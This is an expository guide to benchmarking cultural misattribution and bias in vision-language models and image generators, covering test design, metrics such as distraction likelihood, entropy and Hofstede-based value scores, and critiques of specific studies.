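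The models handled between 70% and 100% of the emergencies correctly. If each model answered once per picture, they made about ten mistakes in 90 answers. The paper lists five of these, and in each one the model named a Western festival: Guy Fawkes Night in Britain, Las Fallas in Spain or Burning Man in the United States. The test also included a Chinese, an Iranian and a Peruvian festival, but the models named none of them in the five listed mistakes.

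The wording of the question probably caused some of these errors, because it assumes there is an event to identify. Yu and colleagues chose it as a stress test, but they did not compare it with a neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?" The study shows that the error can happen, but it covered only ten emergencies, so it gives little idea of how often the error would happen in practice.

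All nine models scored 0% for Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, and at least 60% for Burning Man. A festival's fame seems to matter more than whether it is Western. No model scored above 10% for Samhuinn, a Scottish festival, while GPT-4o scored 42.9% for Inti Raymi in Peru. Some festivals have very few pictures. The scores for Guy Fawkes Night are all multiples of a third, which suggests it has about three. The paper also includes an example of GPT-4o correctly naming Huobajie, although its table gives the model 0% for that festival.

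The study's error tables contain real examples of Models A and B. GPT-4o spread its errors over several festivals, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B defaulted to Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man when it was uncertain.

### Asking for the same fact in different ways

A model's score also depends on the direction of the question. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same everyday facts in three ways. The original question names a region and asks, for example, what people eat there. The reversed question names the food and asks for the region. The picture question shows the food instead of naming it. Each version has 21,782 multiple-choice questions covering 16 regions.

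Across the twelve models in the results table, average accuracy was 54.0% on the original questions, 52.0% on the reversed ones and 69.8% with pictures. The small difference between the two text versions hides large movements by region:

| Region | Original question | Reversed question | Picture question |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
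| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

A bias towards well-known countries would produce this pattern. When the question asks for the region, a model that guesses "the United States" too often will score higher on American pictures and lower on others. It can't make that guess when the question already names North Korea. A test for misattribution should therefore ask for the culture without naming it. The regional averages alone don't prove that this bias is the cause, since they don't show which regions the wrong answers named.

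Tan and colleagues also found that a model answered both the reversed question and its picture version correctly for 42.2% of the facts. When models got the text version right, they also got about 81% of the pictures right, only modestly more than the 70% they got right overall.

The picture scores may be too high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 pictures from prompts that included the region, so the setting or people's clothes may have revealed the answer. In a separate comparison, models scored about the same on real photographs. This suggests that the generated pictures are realistic enough, but it doesn't rule out inflated scores, because real photographs can contain the same clues.

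### Objects assigned to the wrong period

A model can name the right country for an old object and still get the culture wrong. A seal from the Indus Valley and a Mughal manuscript are both part of Indian heritage, but more than 3,000 years separate the people who made them. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAB-VLM, a test for this kind of error. It has 600 multiple-choice questions about objects from a collection of 1,600, divided into eight periods of Indian history.

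OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the best of ten models, with 58.7% overall. It scored 92.1% at choosing which materials did not yet exist when an object was made. It picked the right period from four options 65.0% of the time and put four objects in the right order 37.2% of the time, against 4.2% for guessing. The model seems to know the history of materials better than it can judge an object's age by looking. One reason is that models treated wear as a sign of age. For example, GPT-5.2 placed a weathered sculpture before a well-preserved Indus seal that was many centuries older.

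When models chose the wrong period, 68% of their answers were one period away from the right one. If the wrong options came evenly from the other seven periods, only about 25% of random errors would be that close. In unclear cases, the models tended to choose a period that was too late. An error table shows both patterns if the tester lists the periods in chronological order, because near misses then sit beside the diagonal and answers that are too late all fall on one side of it.

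Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the problem is worse for non-Western heritage, but their test includes only Indian objects, so it can't show this. The same models might do just as badly at dating Greek vases or English furniture.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may mislabel an object because it has never learned about it, or because it fails to apply what it knows. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) separated these causes by giving models the missing facts. It used 1,060 yes-or-no questions about things familiar to speakers of five languages (for example, whether a picture shows a thavil, a South Indian drum). When the answer was no, the question usually named something similar to the object in the picture. The models answered first from the picture alone, and then with a Wikipedia summary, a Wikipedia picture or both.

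The researchers scored answers with F1, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when a model wrongly answers yes or fails to answer yes when it should. From the picture alone, open models scored between 62 and 79, compared with 82 to 88 on a similar test of common objects. GPT-4o scored 89 on both tests.

The Wikipedia summary made most of the open models worse, partly because they answered "yes" more often after reading about the object. Of the seven models that could take text and pictures together, only two improved when given both. People who did not know the objects scored 81 with both, so the material contained enough information, and missing knowledge was not the models' only problem. The models could use the text, but not to tell similar objects apart. On an easier version of the test, with questions such as whether a picture of a drink shows an animal, the summary helped most models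 or did them little harm.

The open models date from 2024 and had at most 11 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the test design still works. A tester can ask each question twice, adding a short description of each candidate the second time. If the model corrects a wrong answer the second time, it was probably missing knowledge. If it is still wrong, it probably can't see the difference or doesn't use it.

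*Pothen* found a related problem in newer models by asking several linked questions about each object. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American manufacturer, as the maker of a serving dish, then labelled the dish European. When models named the right maker, they got at least one of the title, culture, period or place wrong 83.5% of the time. The nine models got the culture right for between 44% and 65% of objects, but got all five fields right for only 2% to 8%.

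### Adding another country's flag or landmark

In ordinary photographs, an object's surroundings often help to identify it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised the object itself. ConfusedTourist, the test set introduced in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, makes the surroundings conflict with the object by adding a flag, a landmark or both from another country. It covers 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments from 57 countries. These 243 items and their altered versions make 5,451 pictures. The researchers asked 14 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, to name each item and its country of origin.

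They chose the other country in two ways, by the cosine similarity between embeddings of the items' written descriptions and by the distance between countries. Each method gives a hard pair, in which the two items or countries are as close as possible, and an easy pair, in which they are as far apart as possible. For descriptions, the hard partner of item *i* is the item *k* with the highest similarity *S*(*i*, *k*). The paper's formula takes the lowest, which contradicts its text, so anyone rebuilding the test should follow the text.

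The researchers added the cue in two ways. In the first, they pasted a flag into the top right corner or a landmark into the bottom left, each at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. In the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redraw the item in a realistic scene in the other country.

Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4% and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9%. Redrawn scenes lowered it more, by an average of 17.34%, compared with 8.43% for pasted cues. These figures seem to be averages over groups of conditions, because the losses for individual models in the supplement are much larger. The table shows the share of answers that named the correct country when the picture included a flag from the farthest or the nearest country.

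| Model | No flag | Pasted, far | Pasted, near | Redrawn, far | Redrawn, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 66.7% | 62.6% | 49.3% | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 43.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 26.1% | 24.2% |

A neighbouring country's flag in the corner of the picture almost halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, while a distant country's flag hardly affected it. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it used the flag to pick a country within a region it had already settled on. For one garment, it first narrowed the origin to West or Central Africa, then chose the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. A flag from outside that region would have been easier to dismiss.

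This is somewhat reasonable, since a flag above a food stall usually matches the food. But the question was where the item originally came from, and the people most likely to lose credit are those whose larger or more familiar neighbour's flag is in the picture.

In the paper's tests with a pasted flag from the nearest country, GPT-5 lost 17 points at the highest reasoning setting and 28 at the lowest. This suggests that longer reasoning helped GPT-5, although the paper finds no significant benefit from letting models reason for longer.

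To look for a mechanism, the researchers examined attention, the weights that set how much each part of a picture counts while the model processes a word. They used an open model, Qwen3-VL 30B, because its errors followed the added cues especially closely. In a picture of Filipino adobo with a Brazilian flag, the model gave the flag much more weight than the food. Certain parts of the prompt, including geographical words, caused much of this. When the researchers removed them, accuracy rose and the weight moved back towards the object. This result is better evidence than the attention maps alone because it shows the effect of a change. But the analysis covers only one model, and in one example with a garment, the edited prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

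### Distraction likelihood and fallback countries

Lower accuracy with a flag doesn't prove that the model followed the flag. It may have lost track of the object and guessed. ConfusedTourist therefore measures distraction likelihood (DL), the share of wrong answers that name the planted country:

DL = wrong answers naming the planted country / all wrong answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong, and 33 of those wrong answers name the country whose flag the tester added. The distraction likelihood is 33/60 = 0.55.

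A report of distraction likelihood should include two other figures. The first is the share of all pictures in which the flag misled the model. A careful model might make only four errors, three of which follow the flag. Its distraction likelihood would be 0.75, although the flag misled it in only 1.5% of the pictures, compared with 16.5% for the first model. The second figure is how often the model named the same country without the flag. If the first model had already made that mistake for nine of the 33 pictures, the flag probably explains only about 24. This matters most for hard pairs, where the flag's country is the one the model would most likely have confused with the right one anyway.

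Across models and regions, distraction likelihood rose as country accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.76. Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined, because whenever a flag makes a model switch from the correct country to the flag's country, accuracy falls and distraction likelihood rises.

The remaining errors, which name neither the right country nor the planted one, show which countries a model tends to fall back on. GPT-5 named India in 9.1% of these cases, China in 6.7% and Japan in 3.0%, whereas an even spread over 57 countries would give each about 1.8%. India and China were also among the three most frequent wrong answers for every other model. As with Country211, the wrong answers are not all Western countries. Some of these errors may be confusion between neighbours, since 20 of the 53 countries listed in the supplement are in Asia (the main paper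 gives the total as 57).

### When an image generator makes the test pictures

An image generator made about half of ConfusedTourist's altered pictures, and it may have changed the item as well as the scene. If the generator drew a Ukrainian blouse with a slightly different pattern, the tested model could fail because the blouse no longer looked Ukrainian, rather than because of the flag.

The researchers checked 130 of the generated pictures by hand and gave them an average of 4.49 out of 5. This only partly answers the objection, because they were scoring their own pictures and their scoring guide covers how naturally the added flag or landmark blends in, not whether the item still looks right. Garments received the lowest marks. The pasted pictures answer the objection better because they leave the item unchanged except where the flag covers it, and accuracy still fell by 8.43% on average.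 Accuracy fell further with the redrawn pictures, which could be because the scene was more convincing, the item was damaged, or both.

CultureMix, the test set from *World in a Frame*, comes closer to providing the missing comparison, a redrawn picture without a misleading cue. Kim and colleagues started with pictures of 247 single dishes from 30 countries and added another dish, a street or landmark as background, or both. People checked the resulting pictures, about 23,000 in all. Adding a cultural background lowered accuracy at naming the country by up to 14 percentage points across ten models. Adding a second dish had much less effect.

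The models did best when the redrawn background came from the dish's own country and worst when it came from another continent, which suggests that redrawing alone did not cause the drop in accuracy. Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear as distractions. Foreign dishes and backgrounds generally lowered its accuracy at least as much as these objects did. They also collected 100 real photographs of two dishes together. Models again did better when both dishes came from the same culture, which supports the result for second dishes but not the larger effect found for backgrounds.

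Distance had the opposite effect in ConfusedTourist, where the nearest country's flag did the most harm. The type of cue may explain the difference. A neighbour's flag identifies a single country that is a believable wrong answer, while a street scene from a nearby country suggests a wider area and can still point the model to the right part of the world.

In CultureMix, about 15% of predictions changed to the country of the distracting dish or background, and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5 but changed its answer to the distractor's country more often, so a ranking by accuracy would not have shown this difference.

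### Changing the person in the picture

A person's appearance can mislead a model, just as a flag can. In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) started with pictures of food, clothing and festivals from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used an image generator to replace each person with someone who looked African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian, and kept the food or clothing the same. The set has about 2,500 pictures.

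Three models named the right country 7.64% less often on average after the change. For British and American items, the loss was nearly always below 15%. For less documented cultures, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 58%. InternVL's fell less, but for several of these cultures it was below 20% to begin with and had little room to fall, so testers should report the starting score next to the drop.

The researchers acknowledge that here too, the generator may have damaged the pictures. When the new person resembled most people in the item's own country, accuracy fell by only 2.04%, so replacing a person doesn't by itself cause most of the loss. This is only a rough check because these edits also changed the picture less.

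In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, all three models were much better at naming Azerbaijani dishes than at placing them in Azerbaijan. They could recognise plov or a kebab, but neighbouring countries share these dishes, and the answer key accepted only the listed country or culture. Asking for the dish's name and country separately at least shows which one the model got wrong.

### What fine-tuning repaired

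Errors caused by the background might be easier to fix than errors caused by missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. Telling the models to focus on the food helped a little. Asking them to reason step by step gave mixed results and often made them rely more on the background. Only fine-tuning (further training) on 5,000 CultureMix pictures produced statistically significant gains.

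They measured accuracy and also consistency, using entropy. For one dish shown against many backgrounds, let *p* be the share of answers that name a particular country. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

with the sum taken over all the countries named. It is 0 if the model always gives the same country, 1 if it divides its answers equally between two and 3 if it divides them equally among eight.

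| Measure | Ovis2.5-9B, before | After | InternVL3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right country, dish alone | 13.89% | 15.28% | 11.11% | 9.72% |
| Right country, with background | 5.65% | 8.59% | 2.14% | 4.16% |
| Entropy, with background | 3.34 | 2.52 | 3.77 | 2.76 |

After training, InternVL3's answers for a single dish varied as much as an even split among seven countries, down from about 14. Accuracy with a background also rose, but both models still named the right country for fewer than one picture in ten. For the dish alone, the percentages fit a test of 72 dishes, so one model gained one correct answer and the other lost one. The extra training therefore taught the models little about where the food came from. Entropy alone would have made the training look much more successful, because a model that gives the same wrong country every time scores a perfect 0.

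## Testing what a generator draws when the prompt leaves culture open or names one

Testing an image generator requires two kinds of prompt. An open prompt, such as "a house", has no geographic cue, so the pictures show the generator's default. A named prompt, such as "a house in Nigeria", can expose wrong elements and flattening. The two need separate scores because a generator that draws accurate Nigerian houses on request may still draw an American suburb when the prompt names no country.

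### Writing the prompts

Open prompts should ask for things that exist everywhere but look different from place to place. For *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) took common nouns from a large set of picture captions and removed those that look much the same everywhere, such as "sky" and "sun". They kept ten, including house, road, wedding and kitchen. Testers also have to watch for hidden cues, since "a Thanksgiving dinner" already points to North America and "a football player" means different sports to British and American readers.

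A prompt that names a place should differ from the open prompt only by adding that place. Basu and colleagues compared "high definition image of a house" with "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". They added "typical" to get the most common form of each thing, but the word may also produce clichés, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the country. "Traditional" is worse because it explicitly requests the clichés the test is meant to detect. The preposition also matters, because "a family from Nigeria", unlike "a family in Nigeria", could be living in London.

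### How many pictures to draw

One picture is enough to show that a generator drew a wrong element for a prompt that names a culture, but establishing what it draws by default takes repeated draws. If a generator draws its default house 95% of the time, the chance that *n* pictures all show that house is 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one picture, 60% for ten and less than 1% for 100. More pictures also give a more precise estimate. If 80% of a generator's houses look American, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points with ten pictures and 8 with 100.

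A hundred pictures per open prompt is therefore a reasonable target. A test for flattening could use the same number to cover 20 ordinary subjects in one country, such as a dentist, a bus stop and an office, with five pictures of each.

Published studies often generate fewer pictures per prompt because commercial systems charge for each one. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) used ten pictures per prompt from open generators but one from commercial ones. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used one for each combination of nationality, activity and generator. Pooling single pictures from many prompts can support a claim about a region, but not about one country.

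Testers should also count refusals. Alsudais had to drop South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's safety filters blocked prompts that named them. A study that reports only the finished pictures would miss this omission by the system.

### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

Basu and colleagues ran both tests on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each picture reflected their surroundings. Each person saw 80 pictures, half from prompts that named no country and half from prompts that named their country.

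For open prompts, the average score was 2.39. Only the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) scored above 3, and Greece and Japan scored lowest, at just under 2. Naming the country raised the average to 3.49. The United States gained only 0.19 points, compared with 1.60 for Japan, since the open prompts had already produced fairly American pictures.

DALL-E 2 scored higher than Stable Diffusion on prompts that named a country (3.78 against 3.19), but on open prompts they scored 2.34 and 2.44 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. A generator can therefore be better at drawing a country on request without producing more varied images by default.

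The study found no link between a country's score and its wealth, but 15 of the 27 countries were European and South Africa was the only African one. Basu and colleagues accept that a sample with more developing countries might show a different pattern. Including "flag" among the ten nouns probably exaggerates the benefit of naming a country, because a flag drawn from a prompt that names no country can be right for only one country.

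CUBE, a test that Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues published in 2024, also measured accuracy and variety separately. It covers about 1,000 items from eight countries, and *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists CUBE's subjects as cuisine, landmarks and art. People rated pictures of named items for accuracy. CUBE measured variety with a version of the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a batch contains. A batch of 100 pictures scores 1 if they are all identical and 100 if they have nothing in common. CUBE's version also weights the score by picture quality.

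Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, later found almost no correlation between this score and local people's ratings of individual pictures. The score can still be useful for measuring variety within a batch, but it isn't meant to predict whether one picture is accurate, so a high score can't replace a test of accuracy.

### Items with few pictures online

Testing a generator on large countries and famous dishes makes it look better than it is. Rege and colleagues therefore collected 300 items from 64 countries, using the links between entries on Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. The items include foods, clothes, buildings and festivals, and many of them rarely appear in training data.

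They also varied how much detail the prompt gave. Banku is a Ghanaian dumpling made of fermented dough. Given only the name, a generator drew a bank. Given the name and "Ghana", it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also described banku as a dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater said that the food looked like a generic dumpling. Using only the most detailed prompt would have hidden the generator's failure to draw food from the name alone.

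Rege and colleagues turned this into a score that needs no real photographs. It compares the pictures generated for an item's name with those generated for its category, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 against "dumpling" and banku scored 0.49. One weakness is that an accurate picture of an unusual dumpling would also score low. Across three generators, the score's correlation with local ratings of how well a picture represented the country was at best 0.22, which is too weak for it to replace those ratings.

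The ratings suggest that cultural accuracy has improved much less than picture quality. Three people from each country rated the pictures from 1 to 5. For how likely they would be to find such a picture in their country, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, averaged 2.72, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, averaged 2.99. The newer model's rating in general comparisons of picture quality implies that viewers would prefer its pictures to the older model's about 93% of the time. Because there were fewer than five items per country on average, the cultural ratings are useful for comparing generators but not countries.

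DALL-E 3 refused to draw 17% of the pictures in this test. Its scores for the rest may be too high or too low, depending on which items its filters blocked.

### Ordinary activities

A generator may draw a sari accurately and still depict a wedding incorrectly. Malakouti and colleagues tested six generators on 576 activities across 16 countries, including greetings, games, meals and funerals. They used the prompt "A photorealistic photo of {activity} in {country}," and the generators produced more than 19,000 pictures.

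To score the pictures, the researchers had language models list the background, clothes, objects, actions and layout expected in each scene. A vision-language model then described each generated picture, and a program compared the two lists. Alignment is the share of expected details that appear in the pictures. Hallucination is the share of depicted details that match nothing on the expected list. Exaggeration measures how much more strongly a picture matches a country's stereotypes than real photographs do. The combined score is the average of alignment, 1 minus hallucination and 1 minus exaggeration. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and the richer countries of the "Global North", this gives (0.40 + 0.54 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.61.

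All six generators scored 0.04 or 0.05 higher for the Global North than for the Global South. This division is rough, because the Global North group contains only the United States and four European countries, and China, in the Global South group, was among the best-scoring countries. The generators did best on concerts and meals and worst on more culturally specific activities, such as celebrations.

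Language models supplied the expected details, and their lists may be worse for a Nigerian funeral than for a German one. Local raters accepted 90% of the details, and only 26 of 378 reported that any were missing, so poor lists are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The combined score also penalizes clichés only lightly. Average exaggeration ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so it lowered the score by at most 0.04.

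### Traditional dress

Alsudais tested for one cliché, people shown in traditional clothing. He had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview draw people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop, then labelled each of the 2,060 pictures for whether it showed such clothing.

| Activity | Pictures with traditional clothing |
|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7% |
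| Drinking coffee at a coffee shop | 42.5% |
| Playing football | 23.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% |
| Working on a laptop | 12.1% |

Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the pictures overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. Because each country appears with the same five activities, the repeated clothing is evidence of flattening.

But some people do wear such clothes every day, so a robe in a coffee shop in Riyadh may be accurate. The study has no figures on what people in each country wear. The label also covered outfits typical of a neighbouring country. This made sense for measuring how often the cliché appears, but it hides cases where the generator dressed people in the wrong country's clothes.

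The sports pictures avoid part of this problem. Alsudais also marked clothes that nobody could sensibly wear for jogging or football, and found them in 15.9% of those pictures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newer system, drew traditional clothing less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%) but drew impractical sports clothes more often (18.2% against 13.6%). Prompt revision, which often added the word "traditional" to DALL-E 3's prompts, may partly explain these differences.

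Local reviewers can distinguish between errors that Alsudais's method would give the same label. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, one outfit was correctly a Pakistani shalwar kameez, but its style was exaggerated and resembled a theatrical costume rather than everyday clothing. Another outfit was a misattribution because it mixed Qazaq, Uzbek and Russian elements.

### Two cultures in one picture

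Most tests name one country per prompt, but people travel and migrate. In *When Cultures Meet*, Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that placed a person from one of five countries at one of 25 landmarks, such as a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge. They varied the person's age and gender and the language of the prompt, and generated 9,000 pictures with two open generators, FLUX and AltDiffusion.

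The researchers expected better results when the person and the landmark came from the same country, but the results were mixed. They used CLIPScore, which compares the embeddings of a picture and its prompt. Pictures of Indian and Vietnamese people at American landmarks scored 0.34, about the same as pictures of Americans at American landmarks (0.33). Pictures of Vietnamese people at Spanish landmarks scored lowest, at 0.28. But CLIPScore often overlooks details, so similar scores don't show that the generators combined the two cultures correctly.

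People who checked 300 of the pictures found that FLUX, when given short prompts, left out the landmark or got it wrong in 15 of 75 pictures. When several language models jointly wrote a more detailed prompt, this fell to 2 of 75, although 38 of those 75 pictures still had errors in the background. The detailed prompts added facts about the landmark, so the improvement doesn't show that using several models helped. One language model writing an equally detailed prompt might have done as well.

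The short prompts all asked for "traditional attire", so they can't show whether the generator would add it unasked. A better test would use the prompt "a Vietnamese girl visiting the Golden Gate Bridge" and record separately whether the bridge is right, whether the girl fits the description, whether a tourist might wear her clothes, and whether the image adds Vietnamese scenery to San Francisco. Repeating the test with the same girl in Hanoi, and with an American girl in both places, would show whether the errors come from the person, the landmark or the combination.

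### Which values fill the gaps

Open prompts leave values undecided, as well as houses and clothes. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, tested whether generators have default values. Their test, VisionValueBench, includes prompts such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". The picture might show students raising their hands for permission to speak, or a teacher leaning towards a student to listen. Both fit the prompt, but they present authority differently.

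The test uses six dimensions from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures by scoring each country on each dimension. A language model turned 2,953 existing questions about these values into scenes that leave the value open. The researchers then removed 180 scenes that prescribed a value, such as one describing a reward for "excellent work performance", which already favours achievement. They used 160 scenes for each dimension, 960 in all.

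The six systems were Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash and three models with published weights, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.0. Each drew the scenes from English and Chinese prompts with no country, with the United States and with China. The main scoring method, Image-Adaptive Evaluation, has four steps:

1. Three VLMs each examine the picture and list visible evidence for either side of a dimension. A teacher leaning towards a speaking student, for example, suggests that the student's voice counts.
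2. The researchers merge identical suggestions and remove the names of the models that made them.
3. The same three VLMs separately check whether each detail is really in the picture and whether it supports the proposed value. They can also add evidence that the list missed.
4. A value counts as supported if at least two of the three VLMs accept some evidence for it.

Scenario-Anticipated Evaluation takes less compute. It lists possible evidence from the prompt alone and reuses the list for every picture of that scene. The VLMs can't add evidence to the list later.

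Either method can find support for side A of a dimension, side B, both or neither. The score is

*S* = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

Suppose 60 pictures support only A, 20 support only B and 20 support both. Then *S* = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. A score of 1 means every picture with evidence supports only A, and −1 means every such picture supports only B. Pictures with no evidence for either side don't count, so adding 100 of them would leave the score at 0.4. A report should therefore also give the share of pictures with any evidence.

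### What the six systems had in common

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six systems, combining English and Chinese prompts with and without a country.

| Dimension | Side A (positive) | Side B (negative) | Image-Adaptive | Scenario-Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Unequal authority | Equal standing | −0.79 to −0.60 | −0.90 to −0.71 |
| Individualism | Personal autonomy | Duty to the group | −0.02 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
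| Achievement | Success and competition | Care and quality of life | −0.21 to −0.06 | −0.47 to −0.19 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Need for certainty | Tolerance of ambiguity | −0.07 to 0.28 | −0.28 to 0.06 |
| Long-term orientation | Perseverance | Quick results and tradition | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| Indulgence | Free enjoyment | Restraint | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.88 |

All six systems leaned strongly towards equality, long-term thinking and enjoyment, and weakly towards care over achievement. The lean towards individualism is less secure, because it reverses for the three commercial systems if all three VLMs have to agree instead of two.

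Naming China instead of the United States raised the power-distance score by an average of 0.31 with English prompts and 0.28 with Chinese ones. It lowered the individualism score by 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. Most scores still leaned the same way, so pictures set in China still mostly showed people as equals. When the prompt named no country, the scores were generally closer to those for the United States than to those for China, especially with English prompts. Similarly, the kitchens look North American when the prompt names no place.

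The language of the prompt mattered much less. Switching from English to Chinese, with no country named, shifted the six-system average by at most 0.09 on any dimension. Individual systems shifted by up to 0.20, but no score changed direction. Switching to Hindi or Thai had similarly small effects on the three commercial systems. Lyu and colleagues left the open models out of this comparison because those models often failed to draw the requested scene from Hindi or Thai prompts. These results cover only values, so the buildings, faces and clothes could still change with the language.

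### How reliable the value scores are

Five people from the researchers' own laboratory checked the scoring on 20 pictures, none from GPT-Image-2 or MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. The image-based method agreed with the majority of reviewers in 80.4% of 240 judgements, but most of the agreement was on values that both judged the picture not to support. The reviewers found support in 97 cases, and the VLMs detected it in only 52 of those. The VLMs rarely reported support that the reviewers rejected, but if they miss one side of a dimension more often than the other, the score will be wrong.

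The two methods disagree on uncertainty avoidance. The image-based method found a need for certainty in five of the six systems, while the scenario-based method found tolerance of ambiguity in all but GPT-Image-2. In the human check, reviewers found ten cases of support on this dimension. The image-based method detected five of them and the scenario-based method detected none. That favours the image-based method, but ten cases are too few to establish whether the systems lean towards certainty or ambiguity.

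Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that opposing values may not be equally easy to depict or recognise, which could also push a score away from zero. For example, a smile readily shows enjoyment, but restraint may leave nothing to see. Scoring real photographs of the same scenes from several countries in the same way would provide a baseline. Until then, comparisons between prompts are safer, because a bias that affects pictures of China and the United States equally cancels out.

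Hofstede's original national scores came from surveys of employees at a single company, IBM, around 1970. In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that such employees could not represent whole nations. The scores can also change a great deal between versions. Older versions put individualism at 91 for the United States and 20 for China, a gap of 71 points, while the 2023 revision that Lyu and colleagues use puts it at 60 and 43, a gap of 17.

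The tendencies the six systems share don't depend on these national scores, though they do depend on Hofstede's choice of dimensions. Lyu and colleagues do rely on the scores when they interpret the effect of naming China as a move towards Chinese values, but it could equally be a move towards a stereotype of China. In one of their examples, adding China to the prompt turned a face-to-face conversation between a guest and a host into a scene where the guest bows slightly and offers a gift with both hands to an older man in a Zhongshan suit. The VLMs rated this scene higher in power distance, but a viewer in Shanghai might see it as a cliché.

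## Testing how the language of the prompt changes the generated picture

Most of the tests described so far used English prompts. A user in Ankara or Cairo may write in Turkish or Arabic instead, and the language can change the picture even when the meaning is the same. Lyu and colleagues found that language had little effect on values, but it may affect visible details differently.

### One prompt in four versions

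A language test needs each prompt in at least two languages, with and without a named culture. For example, a tester could ask two generators to make 100 pictures for each version of the prompt "a traditional building" and count the buildings that look Turkish.

| Prompt | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| English, no place named | 3 | 3 |
| Turkish, no place named | 4 | 70 |
| English, "in Japan" | 0 | 0 |
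| Turkish, "in Japan" | 0 | 35 |

Generator A produces the same pictures for Turkish prompts as for English ones, so the cultural default stays in place. Generator B responds to the language so strongly that it draws 35 Turkish buildings for a Turkish prompt about Japan, which is misattribution. The test needs both open and named prompts, because the open prompts alone would miss B's errors and the named prompts alone would show nothing unusual about A. The English rows show how many Turkish buildings appear without a Turkish prompt.

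A poor translation can produce either result by itself. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, asked native speakers to check machine translations and rewrite any that were correct but sounded unnatural. The translators also had to keep "person" distinct from "man", a distinction that is easily lost in some languages. Lyu and colleagues did not allow cultural adaptation, because a translator who replaces "porridge" with the name of a local dish specifies a culture that the prompt should leave open.

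Testers should also check that each picture shows the requested subject. A generator that detects the language of a Turkish prompt but not its meaning may draw a vaguely Turkish scene without the requested building. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) found that the more non-English text a prompt contained, the less reliably generators drew what was requested.

Ventura and colleagues also separated the effects of words and letters. They wrote each prompt in five versions, shown here for food and Russian:

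- the English prompt, "a photo of food"
- the whole prompt in Russian
- "a photo of" in English, followed by the Russian word for food
- "a photo of Russian food"
- "a photo of food", followed by a meaningless string of Russian letters

If the meaningless string makes the food look Russian, the generator is reacting to the alphabet, since the string has no meaning to follow.

### How much a single letter can do

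The alphabet alone strongly affected the pictures early generators produced. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single Latin letters with homoglyphs, characters from other scripts that look almost the same. Given the prompt "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 generated women of varied appearance. When they replaced the "o" in "of" with a Korean, Arabic or Indian homoglyph, the women's faces, clothes and jewellery changed to match the script.

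They measured the effect with a score called relative bias. It compares pictures made with and without the foreign letter by their similarity to a caption that names the culture:

relative bias = (similarity with the letter − similarity without it) / similarity without it

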